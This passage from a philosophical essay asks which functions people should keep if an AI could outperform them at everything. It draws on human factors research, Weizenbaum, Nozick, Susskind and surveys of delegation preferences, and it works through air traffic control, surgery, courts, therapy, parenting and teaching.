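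The argument has since extended to the profession itself. De Winter and Eisma (2025) argue in *Ergonomics and human factors* that it is fading. They were replying to ten commentaries on their earlier article, and most of the commentators disagreed with them. They give little weight to growing membership and new regulations, which measure activity and may have little to do with impact. They looked instead at a leading robotics conference, where 9 per cent of the 134 papers had "human" in the title and authors hardly cited human factors research.

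De Winter and Eisma also tried giving one of the field's own functions to an AI model. In 1949 the psychologist Grether had measured how quickly and accurately 176 people read nine designs of instrument dial. De Winter and Eisma showed pictures of the nine dials to a Google AI model, had it score them on eight statements, and repeated this 475 times. The model's scores correlated strongly with the error rates and reading times from 1949. If this holds up elsewhere, a model could predict how well people will read an instrument before any volunteers are tested. However, nine dials are very few, and Grether's results may have been in the model's training data. De Winter and Eisma raise that possibility but think people often exaggerate such worries.

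In *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future*, one of the ten commentaries, Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) maintain that the profession "has never been more needed". Among their evidence is a McKinsey study in which companies with strong user-centred design outperformed their competitors by as much as two to one. That is a correlation, and successful companies may have more to spend on design. The study also concerns people as users of technology. A superintelligent system that did all the work would presumably still do it for people, who would have to be able to deal with the system. The profession could therefore still be needed if people no longer worked, so the need for it is little evidence of who should perform which functions.

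The direct reply to Hancock, *Are humans still necessary?*, came from See, Gilpin-McMinn and colleagues (2025). They staged a debate between teams arguing for and against the need for human workers, polled opinion, held roundtable discussions and put the question to AI systems. They conclude that AI may take over routine tasks while humans will likely remain essential for complex decision making, creativity and ethical considerations. They want people to see humans and AI as partners rather than competitors, and they say their own profession has a vital role in improving the partnership.

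Debates and polls are reasonable ways to collect arguments and find out what people believe, but poor ways to find out what machines will be able to do. Asking an AI system doesn't help much, since its answer may largely repeat what people have written on the subject. Complex decision making and creativity look a lot like judgement and improvisation from the 1951 list, and under the hypothetical the AI is better at both. Ethical considerations are harder to place. If See and colleagues mean that people reason about right and wrong more accurately than an AI does, an AI that reasoned better would prove them wrong. But they may mean that people should make some decisions even when a machine would make them more wisely, and no comparison of abilities could disprove that.

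## Why capability alone does not settle an allocation

Anyone who thinks that people should make some decisions even when a machine would make them more wisely needs an argument that doesn't depend on people being good at them. One such argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A comparison of capability tells a designer how well the human and the machine would each perform a function.
2. An allocation settles more than that. It also settles who has authority over the function, who answers for the result, who keeps the skill and who takes part in the work.
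3. Some of these things matter in themselves, and other functions depend on some of them.
4. So two allocations can differ in ways that matter even after the designer knows exactly how well each would perform the function.
5. Therefore "the AI would do this better" does not entail "the AI should do this".

Suppose an AI chooses turns for converging airliners better than any controller. If the airport gives it that function, there will be fewer near misses, but no controller will be able to refuse a turn, explain it to an inquiry, or work one out if somebody switches the AI off. The controllers may also miss having a part in the work, whether or not it made flying safer.

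The argument shows only that measuring an AI's capability is not enough to decide which functions it should perform. The AI might still be the right choice for every function, because the other considerations might also favour it or might be too slight to outweigh its better performance.

A defender of the better-performer rule could attack premise 2, since people often have authority over work, and responsibility for it, without doing it themselves. A transport minister has authority over road building without laying any asphalt. An AI could likewise direct every aircraft's turns while people kept the power to set its rules and shut it down. This narrows the argument considerably, because a reason for people to keep authority over air traffic is not a reason for them to work out each turn. But somebody then has to allocate the authority. If it should go to whoever would exercise it best,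 the same premises apply to exercising authority as to doing the work.

A defender of the rule could also widen the function to include everything that matters, so that it becomes "separating aircraft in a way that people can answer for". A human may perform that function better. However, a description of a function is supposed to leave open who does the work, and this one no longer does. The defender keeps the wording of the rule, but the whole dispute is now about how to describe the function.

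### Values in human factors

Long before the field took superintelligence seriously, human factors researchers recognized that machines should not necessarily perform every function they perform better than people. Alphonse Chapanis, one of the ten psychologists behind the 1951 report, argued in 1965 that social, economic and political values help determine which functions go to machines. A country with little capital and many unemployed workers might reasonably keep people in jobs that a richer country would automate, even though people and machines have the same abilities in both. Martin and colleagues (1991) similarly wrote in *Appropriate Automation* that engineers could no longer be indifferent to how automation affects countries without the education or political power to turn it to their advantage.

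Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983), in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, built such considerations into a procedure for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A small team of engineers and human factors specialists takes each function through a series of questions. In shortened form, they are:

1. Must a machine do it? It must if the conditions would injure a person, if no person could do it, or if law or safety policy requires automation.
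2. Must a person do it? A person must if a law or labour agreement requires it, if people need the function to keep control of policy or of the on/off switch, or if nobody can automate it.
3. Would one of them do it clearly better?
4. If not, should they share it, or should the crew have it because they are already there and on the payroll, or because it keeps them informed?
5. If the matter is still open, which choice is cheaper, or which do the designers prefer?

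Pulliam and colleagues put performance comparisons third, and add that cost, legal restrictions or workers' preferences may override the result. Harold Price, the second author, described the approach again under his own name in 1985.

Under the hypothetical, the answer to the third question assigns every function to the machine unless the answer to the second has already assigned it to a person. Which functions people keep therefore depends entirely on the second question, and a law alone can't settle that. A legislature that reserved a function for people in 1983 can repeal the law, and needs some way of deciding whether it should.

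Pulliam and colleagues argue that people and machines can't have fully equivalent roles even when they are equally capable, because people must keep ultimate control of what they build and must know what the machine is doing when it takes over. In their hypothetical example, a power plant runs unattended for its whole life, but somebody still has to start it and shut it down. They argue that machines exist to do people's work, so people must control them for that purpose.

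They derive six rules from this. People should be able to set the plant's objectives and to start and stop it. They should be able to override the automatic controls, and should know what those controls are doing and why. The controls should take account of what the operator does, the displays should be easy for people to read, and the operator should understand the plant well enough to take over. Most of these rules assume that the operator may someday do better than the machine. The power to set objectives is different because it concerns whose purposes the plant serves.

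Pulliam and colleagues make an exception for automatic safety systems, some of which operators can't fully control. They say people still have ultimate control over these systems because designers and regulators decided in advance how they would respond. That fairly describes an emergency shutdown with a known trigger. But people design every machine, so on a loose enough reading, no machine could break the rule of ultimate human control. The rule is a real restriction only if it requires that the designers could foresee, at least roughly, what they were deciding.

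Later work distinguishes what people must automate from what they can automate. According to *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, a 2025 paper from Idaho National Laboratory, a designer should ask whether complete automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, somebody still has to allocate the functions. An AI that could do everything would make complete automation achievable, but it would not change whether it is mandatory.

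In 1997 the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society held a debate at its annual meeting on the motion that nobody can ever allocate functions between humans and machines on a rational basis. *Can the allocation of function between humans and machines ever be done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) records that Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew spoke for the motion, David Woods and Peter Hancock spoke against it, and Price and Chapanis commented. Five years later Woods was urging designers to stop asking who does what, so he may have been assigned his side in the debate.

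Whether the motion is true depends on what "rational" means. If it means calculating the allocation from a table of abilities, the premises above support the motion. But people choose rationally between a well-paid job and one near their parents without a formula for weighing pay against distance. If a rational allocation only needs reasons that other people can examine and criticise, the motion is too pessimistic.

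The available methods were poor. Beevis and Essens (1997), in *The NATO Defence Research Group Workshop on Function Allocation*, reported that a NATO group had reviewed human engineering techniques and found those for function allocation the weakest. The basic approach had hardly changed in three decades, and most techniques showed only whether people or machines were "better" at something. Such a ranking doesn't show how big the machine's lead is, so it is not much help to a designer who has to decide whether that lead is worth a loss of authority or skill.

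In 2013 Challenger, Clegg and Shepherd took a systems view, in which allocating functions shapes the whole organisation, not just the task. They wanted the people who commission, build and use a system to take part in the decision early. *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that they also favoured describing such choices in terms of risk management, which everyone involved already has to care about. Managers will probably listen to that, but it fits some losses better than others. A surgeon's fatal error is a risk whose probability somebody can estimate, whereas air traffic controllers who are removed from decisions are certain to lose their say on the day of the change.

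Design guidance now commonly includes values. The Usability BoK, an online guide for practitioners, lists ethical issues and whether people want to perform a function among the criteria for allocating it. Such lists rarely help when the criteria conflict, and if an AI could do everything, they would conflict whenever anyone wanted to keep a function.

### Weizenbaum on what computers ought not to do

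Joseph Weizenbaum went further than the human factors researchers, arguing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers ought not to do some tasks, whether or not they can. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning people's statements back into questions. He was dismayed that some psychiatrists hoped such programs would treat patients. When the AI researcher John McCarthy asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, Weizenbaum thought it monstrous even to ask. The question implies that a computer that knew enough should be the judge.

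He objected in particular to projects that would substitute a computer for a person in a function that involves respect, understanding and love between people. He also objected to projects that would have irreversible side effects nobody could entirely foresee, and would allow them only if they met a pressing need that nothing else could readily meet.

The hypothetical affects these objections differently. The first may survive if the point of some functions depends on a person performing them. An AI that foresaw side effects better than any person would weaken the second, though a mistake that nobody can undo would still call for caution. But Weizenbaum also argued in 1976 that, since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. That objection would not apply to a wise computer. His book is known for setting a permanent limit on machines,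 and part of it does, but this argument depends on what machines can do.

### Reasons that lapse and reasons that last

A lasting reason, unlike a performance reason, supports keeping a function human however well a machine performs it. To tell which kind a reason is, we can imagine that the machine is as good at the function as anything could be and that everybody knows it. If the reason no longer applies, it is a performance reason.

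Most of the usual grounds for keeping people in a system turn out to contain some of each.

| Ground | What lapses under the hypothetical | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Error | People catch the machine's mistakes | Nothing |
| Context | People understand the circumstances better | Nothing, unless some people will confide only in a person |
| Trust | Nobody has enough evidence that the machine is reliable | Some people still won't accept it |
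| Accountability | People take more care when they may have to answer for mistakes | The injured are still owed an answer by someone |
| Dignity | The machine handles people crudely | It may be an insult if no person considers one's case |
| Skill | People must be ready to take over from a worse machine | People may value being able to do things |
| Consent | People refuse because they expect bad results | People may have a right to refuse anyway |

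The right-hand column lists candidates, and each needs its own defence. Almost nothing remains of the arguments from error and context, which are important in the ordinary case for human controllers and doctors. Whether trust remains a reason depends on whether people can tell that the AI is better. If they can't, they have good reason to withhold trust until the evidence comes in. A passenger who still refuses to fly after seeing the evidence is withholding her consent rather than disputing the AI's reliability, and the question becomes whether she is entitled to do so.

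The two kinds of reason easily occur together, as a recent proposal shows. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, then averaging the scores. They recommend more human oversight for systems with higher averages. Their example is an imaginary system that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision. They give it about 3.0 and suggest requiring a lawyer to approve the important clauses.

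One worry about having an AI system draft legal documents is that it may insert a clause that harms the client without anyone noticing. This worry goes away if the system drafts better than the lawyer and spots bad clauses more reliably. Another worry is that when a clause causes harm, no person may have chosen it, and the law can't hold the system responsible. Better drafting would make such cases rarer but wouldn't give the client anyone to hold responsible.

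Even so, a legislature could already deal with the second worry by making law firms pay for all damage their systems cause. A lasting reason is one that still holds as the machine improves, though other changes may remove it. This matters when someone defends a human role by citing current law, because changing the law may be easier than keeping the role.

Chiappetta and Mahari also point out that developers choose how long a system remembers, how far ahead it plans and which tools it may use. Nobody has yet validated their index, but this observation doesn't depend on it. Developers can restrict a system to less than its full capability, so even perfect knowledge of what it can do doesn't determine its level of automation.

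The test gives a fairly lopsided result for the six air traffic functions. Hardly anyone has a stake in who or what measures an aircraft's position or predicts conflicts, apart from wanting it done correctly, so both functions should go to the AI.

Choosing how to resolve a conflict between aircraft raises questions of fairness, because a turn may spare one airline a delay by giving it to another, or send the noise over a different suburb. People can settle these questions in advance by including rules for sharing delay and noise in the goals. Each turn can then be calculated from those rules.

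Pilots have to obey air traffic instructions, but that authority doesn't require a person to issue each one. The law gives traffic lights authority over drivers, and people don't expect a police officer to direct traffic at every junction instead. Some of any remaining human pilots might be calmer when they hear a familiar controller, but that is a reason based on performance, and the hypothetical assumes the AI would calm them better.

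This leaves setting safety goals and answering for accidents. An AI could work out how many collisions and how much delay to expect from each possible standard, and under the third reading of the hypothetical it would also choose the best one. People who fly, or who live under the flight path, may still have a claim to decide what risks they run. Who answers after a crash depends on what accountability requires, which is a separate problem. Either way, nearly everything the controllers of 1951 did goes to the AI, and capability is enough to decide who performs those functions once somebody has set the goals.

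### The people who die when a worse performer stays

If people exercise their claim to set safety goals and choose a worse standard than the AI would have chosen, more aircraft may collide. Every lasting reason to keep a function with people leads to worse results when they perform it less well than the AI would, and those who suffer the results are often not the ones who value human involvement.

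Suppose human surgeons make a fatal error in 0.5 per cent of operations and an AI surgeon in 0.1 per cent. Over 100,000 operations, human errors would kill 500 patients and AI errors 100. Keeping surgery human would therefore mean 400 more deaths, or one for every 250 operations, which might be a year's work for many surgeons.

A hospital that knows these figures and keeps its surgeons is choosing an option in which more of its patients die. If it bought a drug with five times the death rate of an equally good drug at the same price, nobody would accept the excuse that its staff enjoyed prescribing it. By the same reasoning, anyone responsible for other people's safety has a duty to delegate a dangerous function to a person or machine known to perform it more safely, unless there is a very good reason not to.

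The hospital can't claim for long that it doesn't know whether the AI is safer. With error rates this far apart, a trial with about 3,000 operations in each group would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. On average, 15 patients would die of errors in the human group and 3 in the AI group. It might take thirty million flights to learn that an air traffic system is safer, but a large hospital network could compare surgeons within months.

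The victims are easy to overlook. Of the 500 deaths, 400 are avoidable, but nobody can tell which, because each looks like an ordinary surgical death. No family can show that its own relative would have lived. If the AI had caused 400 extra deaths, there would be an outcry, and it is hard to see why 400 deaths from leaving things as they are should count for less. The hospital does more than fail to prevent these deaths, because it assigns the surgeon to the patient.

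An informed adult may choose a human surgeon and accept an additional 4 in 1,000 chance of dying, just as she may choose to climb mountains. The surgeon can't make that choice for her, however much his craft means to him. Most citizens' preference for human surgery doesn't seem enough to justify the risk either, if the patient doesn't share it. Children are a harder case. Parents make risky choices for them all the time, but courts sometimes step in, and an unnecessary fivefold risk of a fatal error might well be a reason to do so.

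Air traffic differs from surgery because nobody can choose a controller for one aircraft alone. If a passenger who prefers a human controller gets one, everyone in the same airspace is exposed to that controller's mistakes. The allocation therefore has to be decided collectively rather than by individual consent, and some of those outvoted will bear the risk unwillingly.

The duty applies to safeguards as well as to surgeons. *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a dilemma over medical algorithms that keep learning from new data. Regulators can inspect a frozen algorithm properly, but one that keeps learning may make better decisions, which could save lives in acute care. Suppose freezing the algorithm for inspection raises the AI surgeon's rate of fatal errors from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, or 20 more deaths per 100,000 operations. Inspection may save more lives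 than that by catching dangerous changes. If it doesn't, its defenders owe those 20 patients the same kind of explanation as the hospital owed the 400.

A supporter of human surgeons might answer that a hospital needs them in case a war or a power cut takes the AI offline. That can be right even if the AI never operates worse than a person. Suppose surgeons stay in practice by doing 1,000 operations a year, and 4 more patients die each year than if the AI had done those operations. Suppose also that the surgeons would save 2,000 people during a year without the AI. Keeping them in practice then saves lives on average if such a year comes more often than once in 500 years (4 ÷ 2,000 = 0.2 per cent a year). If simulators would keep the surgeons just as skilled, the 4 deaths are unnecessary.

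Under this answer, the duty to delegate still holds and applies to the health system as a whole. This is a good argument for some human surgery, but it is based on saving lives, and it would no longer hold if the AI became certain to stay available. It also doesn't determine who the 1,000 patients should be.

The duty may require too much. If an AI could raise children with fewer fatal accidents than their parents have, the same reasoning would seem to require parents to hand their children over, which hardly anybody would accept. A defender can plausibly reply that growing up without parents is a terrible loss for a child, so the AI isn't better overall. But that changes the argument, because the defender is now counting something besides deaths.

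### Weights and constraints

The defender of delegation can make that change everywhere. Taking part in one's work, having a say and being able to do things are all good outcomes, the argument goes, so they belong in the sum with the lives saved. The value of an allocation *a* might then be

*V*(*a*) = *w*₁*S*(*a*) + *w*₂*P*(*a*) + *w*₃*A*(*a*),

where *S* measures safety, *P* participation and *A* people's authority over their affairs, and each *w* is the weight of one of these goods. The right allocation is the one with the highest total.

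The better-performer rule still fails because *P* and *A* depend on who performs the function. An allocation may therefore be less safe and still have the higher total. The premises at the start of this section are compatible with maximising the total, provided it includes everything that matters.

But weights do limit how much worse a result we should accept to keep people involved. Keeping surgery human for the sake of participation is right only if the participation is worth one life lost in every 250 operations, and few surgeons would claim that theirs is. If an AI running a village library would merely lend out a few more books, though, the villagers' pleasure in running it themselves could easily be worth more. On this view people keep many functions, mostly ones where mistakes do little harm.

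The AI's better calculation doesn't settle who should do the weighing, either. Somebody has to choose the weights, and *A* may be lower if people don't make that choice themselves.

Some values seem to act as constraints, which exclude an option instead of being weighed against its benefits. The philosopher Robert Nozick called these "side constraints" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and he distinguished respecting a right from trying to minimise the number of times anyone violates it. For example, a surgeon might be able to prevent two other surgeons from operating on patients who refuse, but only by operating on a refusing patient himself. If such operations were simply bad outcomes, he should do it, since one is fewer than two. Most people think the patient's refusal rules the operation out, even though it would reduce the total.

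The nuclear plant procedure has the same structure. Once a team finds that the law requires a person to perform a function, it treats the law as a constraint, and no improvement in machine performance reopens the question. But the legislators may have reserved the function for people only because the machines of the time were unreliable. If so, the law itself was based on performance, and better machines are grounds for repealing it.

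A maximiser can imitate constraints by giving each person a separate ranking of outcomes. The surgeon's ranking places "I operate on someone who refuses" below "two other surgeons do so". This gives the right verdict but abandons the idea of a single total that is the same for everyone. The AI's skill at maximising then no longer shows that it should take over, because there is no single total for it to maximise on everybody's behalf.

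Moral constraints are harder to defend when many lives are at stake. Many people who would forbid operating on one unwilling patient to save five others would allow it to save a million. If the constraint can be overridden, someone has to say at what point, and it is hard to see how to do that without something like weighing the harm against the benefit. It would be rash to base the case for human control on constraints that nothing could override.

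Constraints don't always favour human performers either. If a patient's refusal is enough to rule out an AI surgeon, her choice of the AI should also prevent the hospital from giving her a human surgeon just to keep him in practice. The constraint protects her decision, whichever surgeon she chooses. In surgery, then, consent and the 400 deaths are both reasons to offer the AI to everyone and let those who want a human surgeon ask for one.

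People can't each choose their own safety standard for air traffic, because everyone in the same airspace has to fly under the same one. The AI may choose a better standard than the public would, which matters a great deal, but choosing well doesn't give it the public's agreement. People could agree to let the AI choose, and its choice would then have their authority, at least until they changed their minds.

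## Functions whose point depends on a human performing them

The public could let an AI choose the safety standard for air traffic, but only the public can give that permission. Even if the AI drafted the referendum question, predicted the exact result and counted the ballots, voters would still have to approve the arrangement.

A function is agent-dependent if it loses some or all of its point unless a particular person, or at least some human, performs it. People defending a threatened job could abuse this idea by including the jobholder in the definition of the work.

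One way to tell whether a function's point depends on a human performing it is to imagine a machine doing it with an identical result while everybody believes a person did it. If a machine secretly spaced the planes landing at an airport, the passengers would lose nothing they wanted. But a widow who treasures a letter of apology from the driver who killed her husband has lost a great deal if the driver's phone wrote and sent it without his knowledge.

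Three quite different sorts of function pass this test:

- **Acts that only one person can perform.** Only the patient can consent to her operation, only Tom can make Tom's promise or apologise for what Tom did, and nobody can learn French on a pupil's behalf.
- **Functions that some human must perform.** A people can govern itself through almost any of its members, but if a machine rules without them, they aren't governing themselves.
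- **Functions that people merely prefer a human to perform.** Singing at a live concert is an example.

A concert needs a human singer only if the audience cares whether the singer is human. Self-government needs humans even if nobody cares who rules, because citizens ruled by a machine aren't governing themselves, however content they might be. If citizens stopped caring who ruled them, self-government might be worthless to them, but they would have given it up, not transferred it to a machine.

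### What nobody can do for someone else

If a hospital operated on sleeping patients because an AI predicted, with 99.9 per cent accuracy, that they would agree, 999 of every 1,000 would have said yes. All 1,000 would still have a complaint, because they never consented, and a prediction is only evidence of what they would have decided. Perfect accuracy would spare the one patient who would have refused, but the other 999 would still not have been asked.

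Doctors rely on guesses about what a patient would agree to when the patient is unconscious and the operation can't wait. The guess stands in for consent that nobody can get, and an AI might well guess better than the patient's relatives. So an AI could take over the function of deciding for people who can't decide for themselves.

People can also let others make commitments for them. A woman who gives her lawyer power of attorney has to honour the contracts he signs for her. If the law allowed it, she could give an AI the same power, and it might then make nearly all her business promises. She would still have to grant the power herself, but that might take only a single signature. Apologies are harder to delegate this way. If Tom authorised an AI to apologise for whatever he might do in future, the apologies would be close to insults.

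Learning is a different case. A pupil studies French to be able to speak it, and nobody else can have that ability for her. Studying is so far the only way to get it, but if a device could someday put French straight into her head, she would have what she wanted without the work.

An AI may be able to make promises of its own. A homeowner who wants a dry roof might prefer a guarantee from an AI that never fails to one from a well-meaning roofer who sometimes does. The AI wouldn't be making the roofer's promise, but it would make that promise unnecessary. The same could happen to a large share of the promises people now make for a living.

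### The dilemma about "everything"

People would have something left to do however "every function" is defined. If it includes acts such as consenting to one's own surgery, no machine could perform every function, however capable it is. If it excludes such acts, a machine could, but people would still perform the excluded acts.

This argument is sound, but it doesn't achieve much. No other human can give the patient's consent either, so the machine's inability to give it isn't a lack of skill. A defender of the hypothetical can restate it to cover only functions that more than one person or machine could perform, and every job in the hospital would still be included.

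The functions left to people would mostly take little time. If an adult spends twenty minutes a day agreeing, refusing, promising and apologising, which seems a generous estimate, that is about 2 per cent of waking life. These functions matter more for the authority they give people. A patient may spend ten minutes deciding on a six-hour operation, but the AI surgeon is not allowed to begin without her consent.

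Learning and friendship are exceptions, since each can fill a lifetime, and only the friends can carry on a friendship. People could stay very busy with things an AI can't do for them, but hardly anyone would pay them for it. None of these functions protects an existing occupation either. A patient's right to consent to surgery, for example, doesn't entitle a human surgeon to perform the operation.

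### Four jobs, with the best case for the machine

Most jobs combine some functions that depend on who performs them with many that don't. A criminal judge, for instance, helps establish the facts, applies the law, sets a sentence, and condemns the offender in the community's name.

The best argument for an AI judge is that it would imprison fewer innocent people. Say that human courts wrongly convict someone in 2 of every 100 trials and an AI court in 2 of every 1,000. Over 10,000 trials, human courts would convict 200 innocent people and the AI would convict 20, so keeping human judges would send 180 more innocent people to prison. The AI could also try a case the day after the arrest, so nobody would wait months in a cell. It is also not obvious that human judges set a high standard. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) cites research on bail decisions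 in which human performance was not the best achievable.

The philosopher John Tasioulas finds a kind of solidarity in one human judging another, because both have a rational nature and the chance to exercise it. That solidarity is unlikely to be much comfort to someone wrongly imprisoned. A better argument is that a conviction involves condemnation. A detective's report can establish that a man committed a crime, but a court that convicts him also blames him on behalf of the community. A machine probably can't do that unless some members of the community make the judgement their own. If a defendant discovered that his judge was an actor reading out a machine's text, he could reasonably say that nobody had judged him.

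That supports dividing the job. The AI could establish the facts and propose a verdict, which a human judge or jury would adopt or reject. Some of the 180 wrongful convictions would come back if the humans could overturn both guilty and not-guilty verdicts, but none would if they could only acquit. More guilty people would go free, and some of them would commit further crimes, but courts already accept that result when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

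The case for using an AI is stronger in therapy, because most patients come to get better. If an AI helped 70 of every 100 depressed patients recover and human therapists helped 50, keeping therapy human would leave 20 more of them ill. The AI would also be available at any hour and cost very little, and some patients would tell it things they'd be ashamed to tell a person.

The economist Daniel Susskind offers a reason to want a human anyway. He thinks machines have made great progress at understanding people's emotions but none at feeling them, and he expects none until a machine is in some sense conscious. A patient who wants somebody to feel her grief with her won't get that from an AI. But this is a reason to want someone who can feel, and it would no longer favour humans if machines came to feel too. It may not favour therapists much either, since anyone who fully shared the grief of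 eight patients a day would soon have to stop, and a sister or an old friend might do it better. Most therapy could probably be left to AI, as long as patients who want a human can have one.

Almost no single parenting task depends on who does it. A baby loses nothing if a machine changes its nappy. But a mother who handed over every task would give up much of loving her child, because loving a child consists largely of doing things for it. Friends can likewise miss any one dinner together and stay friends, but not all of them. This is a serious problem for anyone who allocates functions one at a time. A designer could correctly find that a machine does each task better than the mother, give it all of them, and leave the child with no mother in any sense that matters.

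The case for letting an AI raise a child is strongest when the child has no parents, or violent ones. For a child who would otherwise grow up in an institution where the staff keep changing, a patient AI that stayed for eighteen years might be far better. Adoption shows that people become irreplaceable to a child by staying, whether or not they are her birth parents. A child could become attached to an AI in the same way, and removing it might then hurt her as badly as losing a parent. It is less clear that the AI would love her back. If it didn't, she might one day feel cheated, even after a happy childhood. This is a fairly good case for using an AI where no willing parent exists, but a poor one for replacing parents who are doing their job.

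Teachers have the weakest claim of the four. The pupil has to do the learning, but it doesn't follow that a human has to explain fractions. An AI could tutor every child individually and see exactly where each one went wrong, which a teacher with thirty pupils can't do. Teachers may answer that children work harder for someone they admire, but that argument is about results, and under the hypothetical the AI also motivates children better.

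Human teachers may still be needed as examples. A teacher who loves mathematics shows a child that a person can come to love it, which a machine could not show her, however skilled it was. This seems to require a human, but it doesn't require a profession, since an enthusiastic aunt or an older pupil could do it in their spare time.

### Susskind on the paid work that would remain

Susskind gives three reasons why some paid work would remain for people even if machines could perform all economically useful tasks more productively. The first is comparative advantage, though he admits that it doesn't guarantee a living wage. In his models, wages can fall to zero as the tasks left for people dwindle. The second is that people prefer a human for some tasks, and the third is that they think a human ought to perform others.

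He divides the preferences into aesthetic ones, a taste for achievement, and a wish for empathy. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling partly because a human painted it. Chess is his best example of achievement. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov hoped people would stay useful by playing in teams with machines. In 2017 a program called AlphaZero trained against itself for a day, then played a hundred games against the best existing chess program and lost none. It is no longer clear that a human adds anything to such a team. Yet by 2022 chess was more popular than it had been for decades, because people like to watch other people play.

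Susskind doesn't think every job with a human touch is safe from automation. Many shoppers who used to deal with friendly cashiers now use automatic checkouts, and many taxpayers who used to see accountants now use tax software, because their aim was to pay for their shopping or file their taxes. He thinks professionals who say a task needs empathy are often describing how people have always done it.

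Susskind's moral limits cover tasks such as sentencing offenders and firing weapons. They also cover aligning AI, or making sure its actions fit human values. Most researchers treat this as work for people, but Susskind notes that OpenAI planned in 2022 to eventually train AI systems to do alignment research. His account leaves out consent and apology, presumably because they aren't paid work.

Susskind himself raises the objection that these preferences may fade as people get used to machines. Most people would give up a human doctor for a large enough improvement in diagnosis. He adds that audiences might even come to prefer a machine's music because they are astonished that one system could capture the whole of human experience.

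Chess is some evidence against the objection, since people are still interested in human players after nearly thirty years of computers beating them. A preference for human work can also grow as that work becomes rarer. Handmade furniture became a luxury once factories could make furniture cheaply. The preference seems most likely to last where people come for the human effort itself, as in a race, and most likely to fade where that effort was a pleasant extra, as with the cashier.

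Even a modest preference for human performers could support many people in a rich enough economy. If people spent a twentieth of their income on human performance, and machines had made the economy twenty times as large, the performers' combined income would equal the income of the whole economy today. But a few famous singers could take most of that money.

The moral limits have a different weakness. Susskind argues that if a moral case for human performers gives any weight to results, good enough machine performance must outweigh it. Only a view that ignores results avoids this problem, and he expects its supporters to waver as machines' results improve. This seems right about judges, where 180 wrongful convictions are hard to ignore. The argument applies differently to consent. Better results might justify an emergency operation without the patient's consent, but predicting what the patient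 would choose is still not the same as getting consent.

### What people say they would hand over

Surveys could help show which preferences for humans are really doubts about machines, but only if researchers tell respondents that the machine is better, which most haven't done.

Lubars and Tan's own survey is an early example. They recruited people in the United States through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and asked each of them about one of 100 tasks, ranging from breaking up with a partner to diagnosing cancer. Half imagined doing the task themselves and half imagined asking someone else to do it. Everyone answered "what level of AI/machine assistance would you prefer?" on a scale from 1, where the person works alone, to 4, where the AI works alone. After the researchers discarded a few careless responses, 992 remained, about five per task in each half.

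The most common answer was 2, meaning that the human leads and the AI assists. Lubars and Tan counted an average of 3.5 or more as a preference for full automation, and no task reached it. Trust in the machine's ability was the best predictor of people's answers, with a correlation of 0.52 among those who imagined doing the task and 0.59 among the rest. So doubts about performance probably explain much of the reluctance to automate fully. But nobody told the respondents how good the AI was, and their answers mix these doubts with objections that a better machine wouldn't remove.

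Two of the tasks hint at the difference. Respondents rated the AI's ability similarly for reading bedtime stories to their child (3.2 out of 5) and scheduling a business meeting (3.6), but they were far more willing to delegate the meeting (3.0) than the stories (1.8). They were even less willing to delegate jury duty (1.4), but they rated the AI's ability there at only 1.2, so distrust alone might explain their reluctance. These results are only suggestive, since each task had about five respondents, and AI systems have improved enormously since 2019.

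Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) came closer to the hypothetical of an AI that could do everything in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 US adults who had already used AI. Each respondent judged nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it "could do this task for you completely". Answers ranged from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

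Only 15 per cent of the answers were "the entire amount", and 16 per cent were "none". Travel had the highest average, 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Medicine and physical health averaged 1.95 and creative work 1.93. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, 1.51, and almost a third of the answers there were "none".

Respondents seem to have considered that an AI able to do a task completely might still do it badly. Each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with wanting almost half a point more automation. The worry that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling looks more like a lasting reason to limit it. People with this worry wanted less automation even when the researchers held trust constant, but the effect was small, at about 0.08 of a point for each step of worry.

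The survey also found that respondents who had already used AI for a task wanted about 0.16 of a point more automation of it, roughly the increase that an extra third of a point of trust would predict. General familiarity with language models made no detectable difference. The first result fits the idea that people's preference for humans fades as they use AI, but people who like automation probably also try it sooner. To find out which comes first, researchers would have to follow the same people for years.

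Wheeler and colleagues conclude from the written comments that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps the final decision. One respondent wanted an AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The comments give this conclusion only limited support, since just 8.8 per cent of the usable ones explicitly reserved approval, review or a veto for a person, while 48 per cent asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the finished work. Some people may have taken their own approval for granted, because the question was open-ended and about how the AI should do the task. The respondents were also unusually keen on AI, with 62 per cent viewing it positively.

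### Doubts about performance and objections that persist

In *Performance or Principle* (2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, Simon Friis and James Riley presented a survey designed to separate the two. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 US adults rated a sample from 940 occupations. They rated each occupation twice, first considering AI with its current abilities, then imagining AI that could exceed humans at the job and cost less. Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for something is wrong whatever the benefits.

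Their abstract, which *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces, puts the number of ratings at 23,570, or about 25 for each occupation. The public supported automating 30 per cent of occupations with current AI and 58 per cent with the superior AI. About 12 per cent stayed off limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. On a scale from 1 to 7, the repugnance scores included:

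| Occupation | Repugnance |
|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 |
| Marriage counsellors and family therapists | 5.64 |
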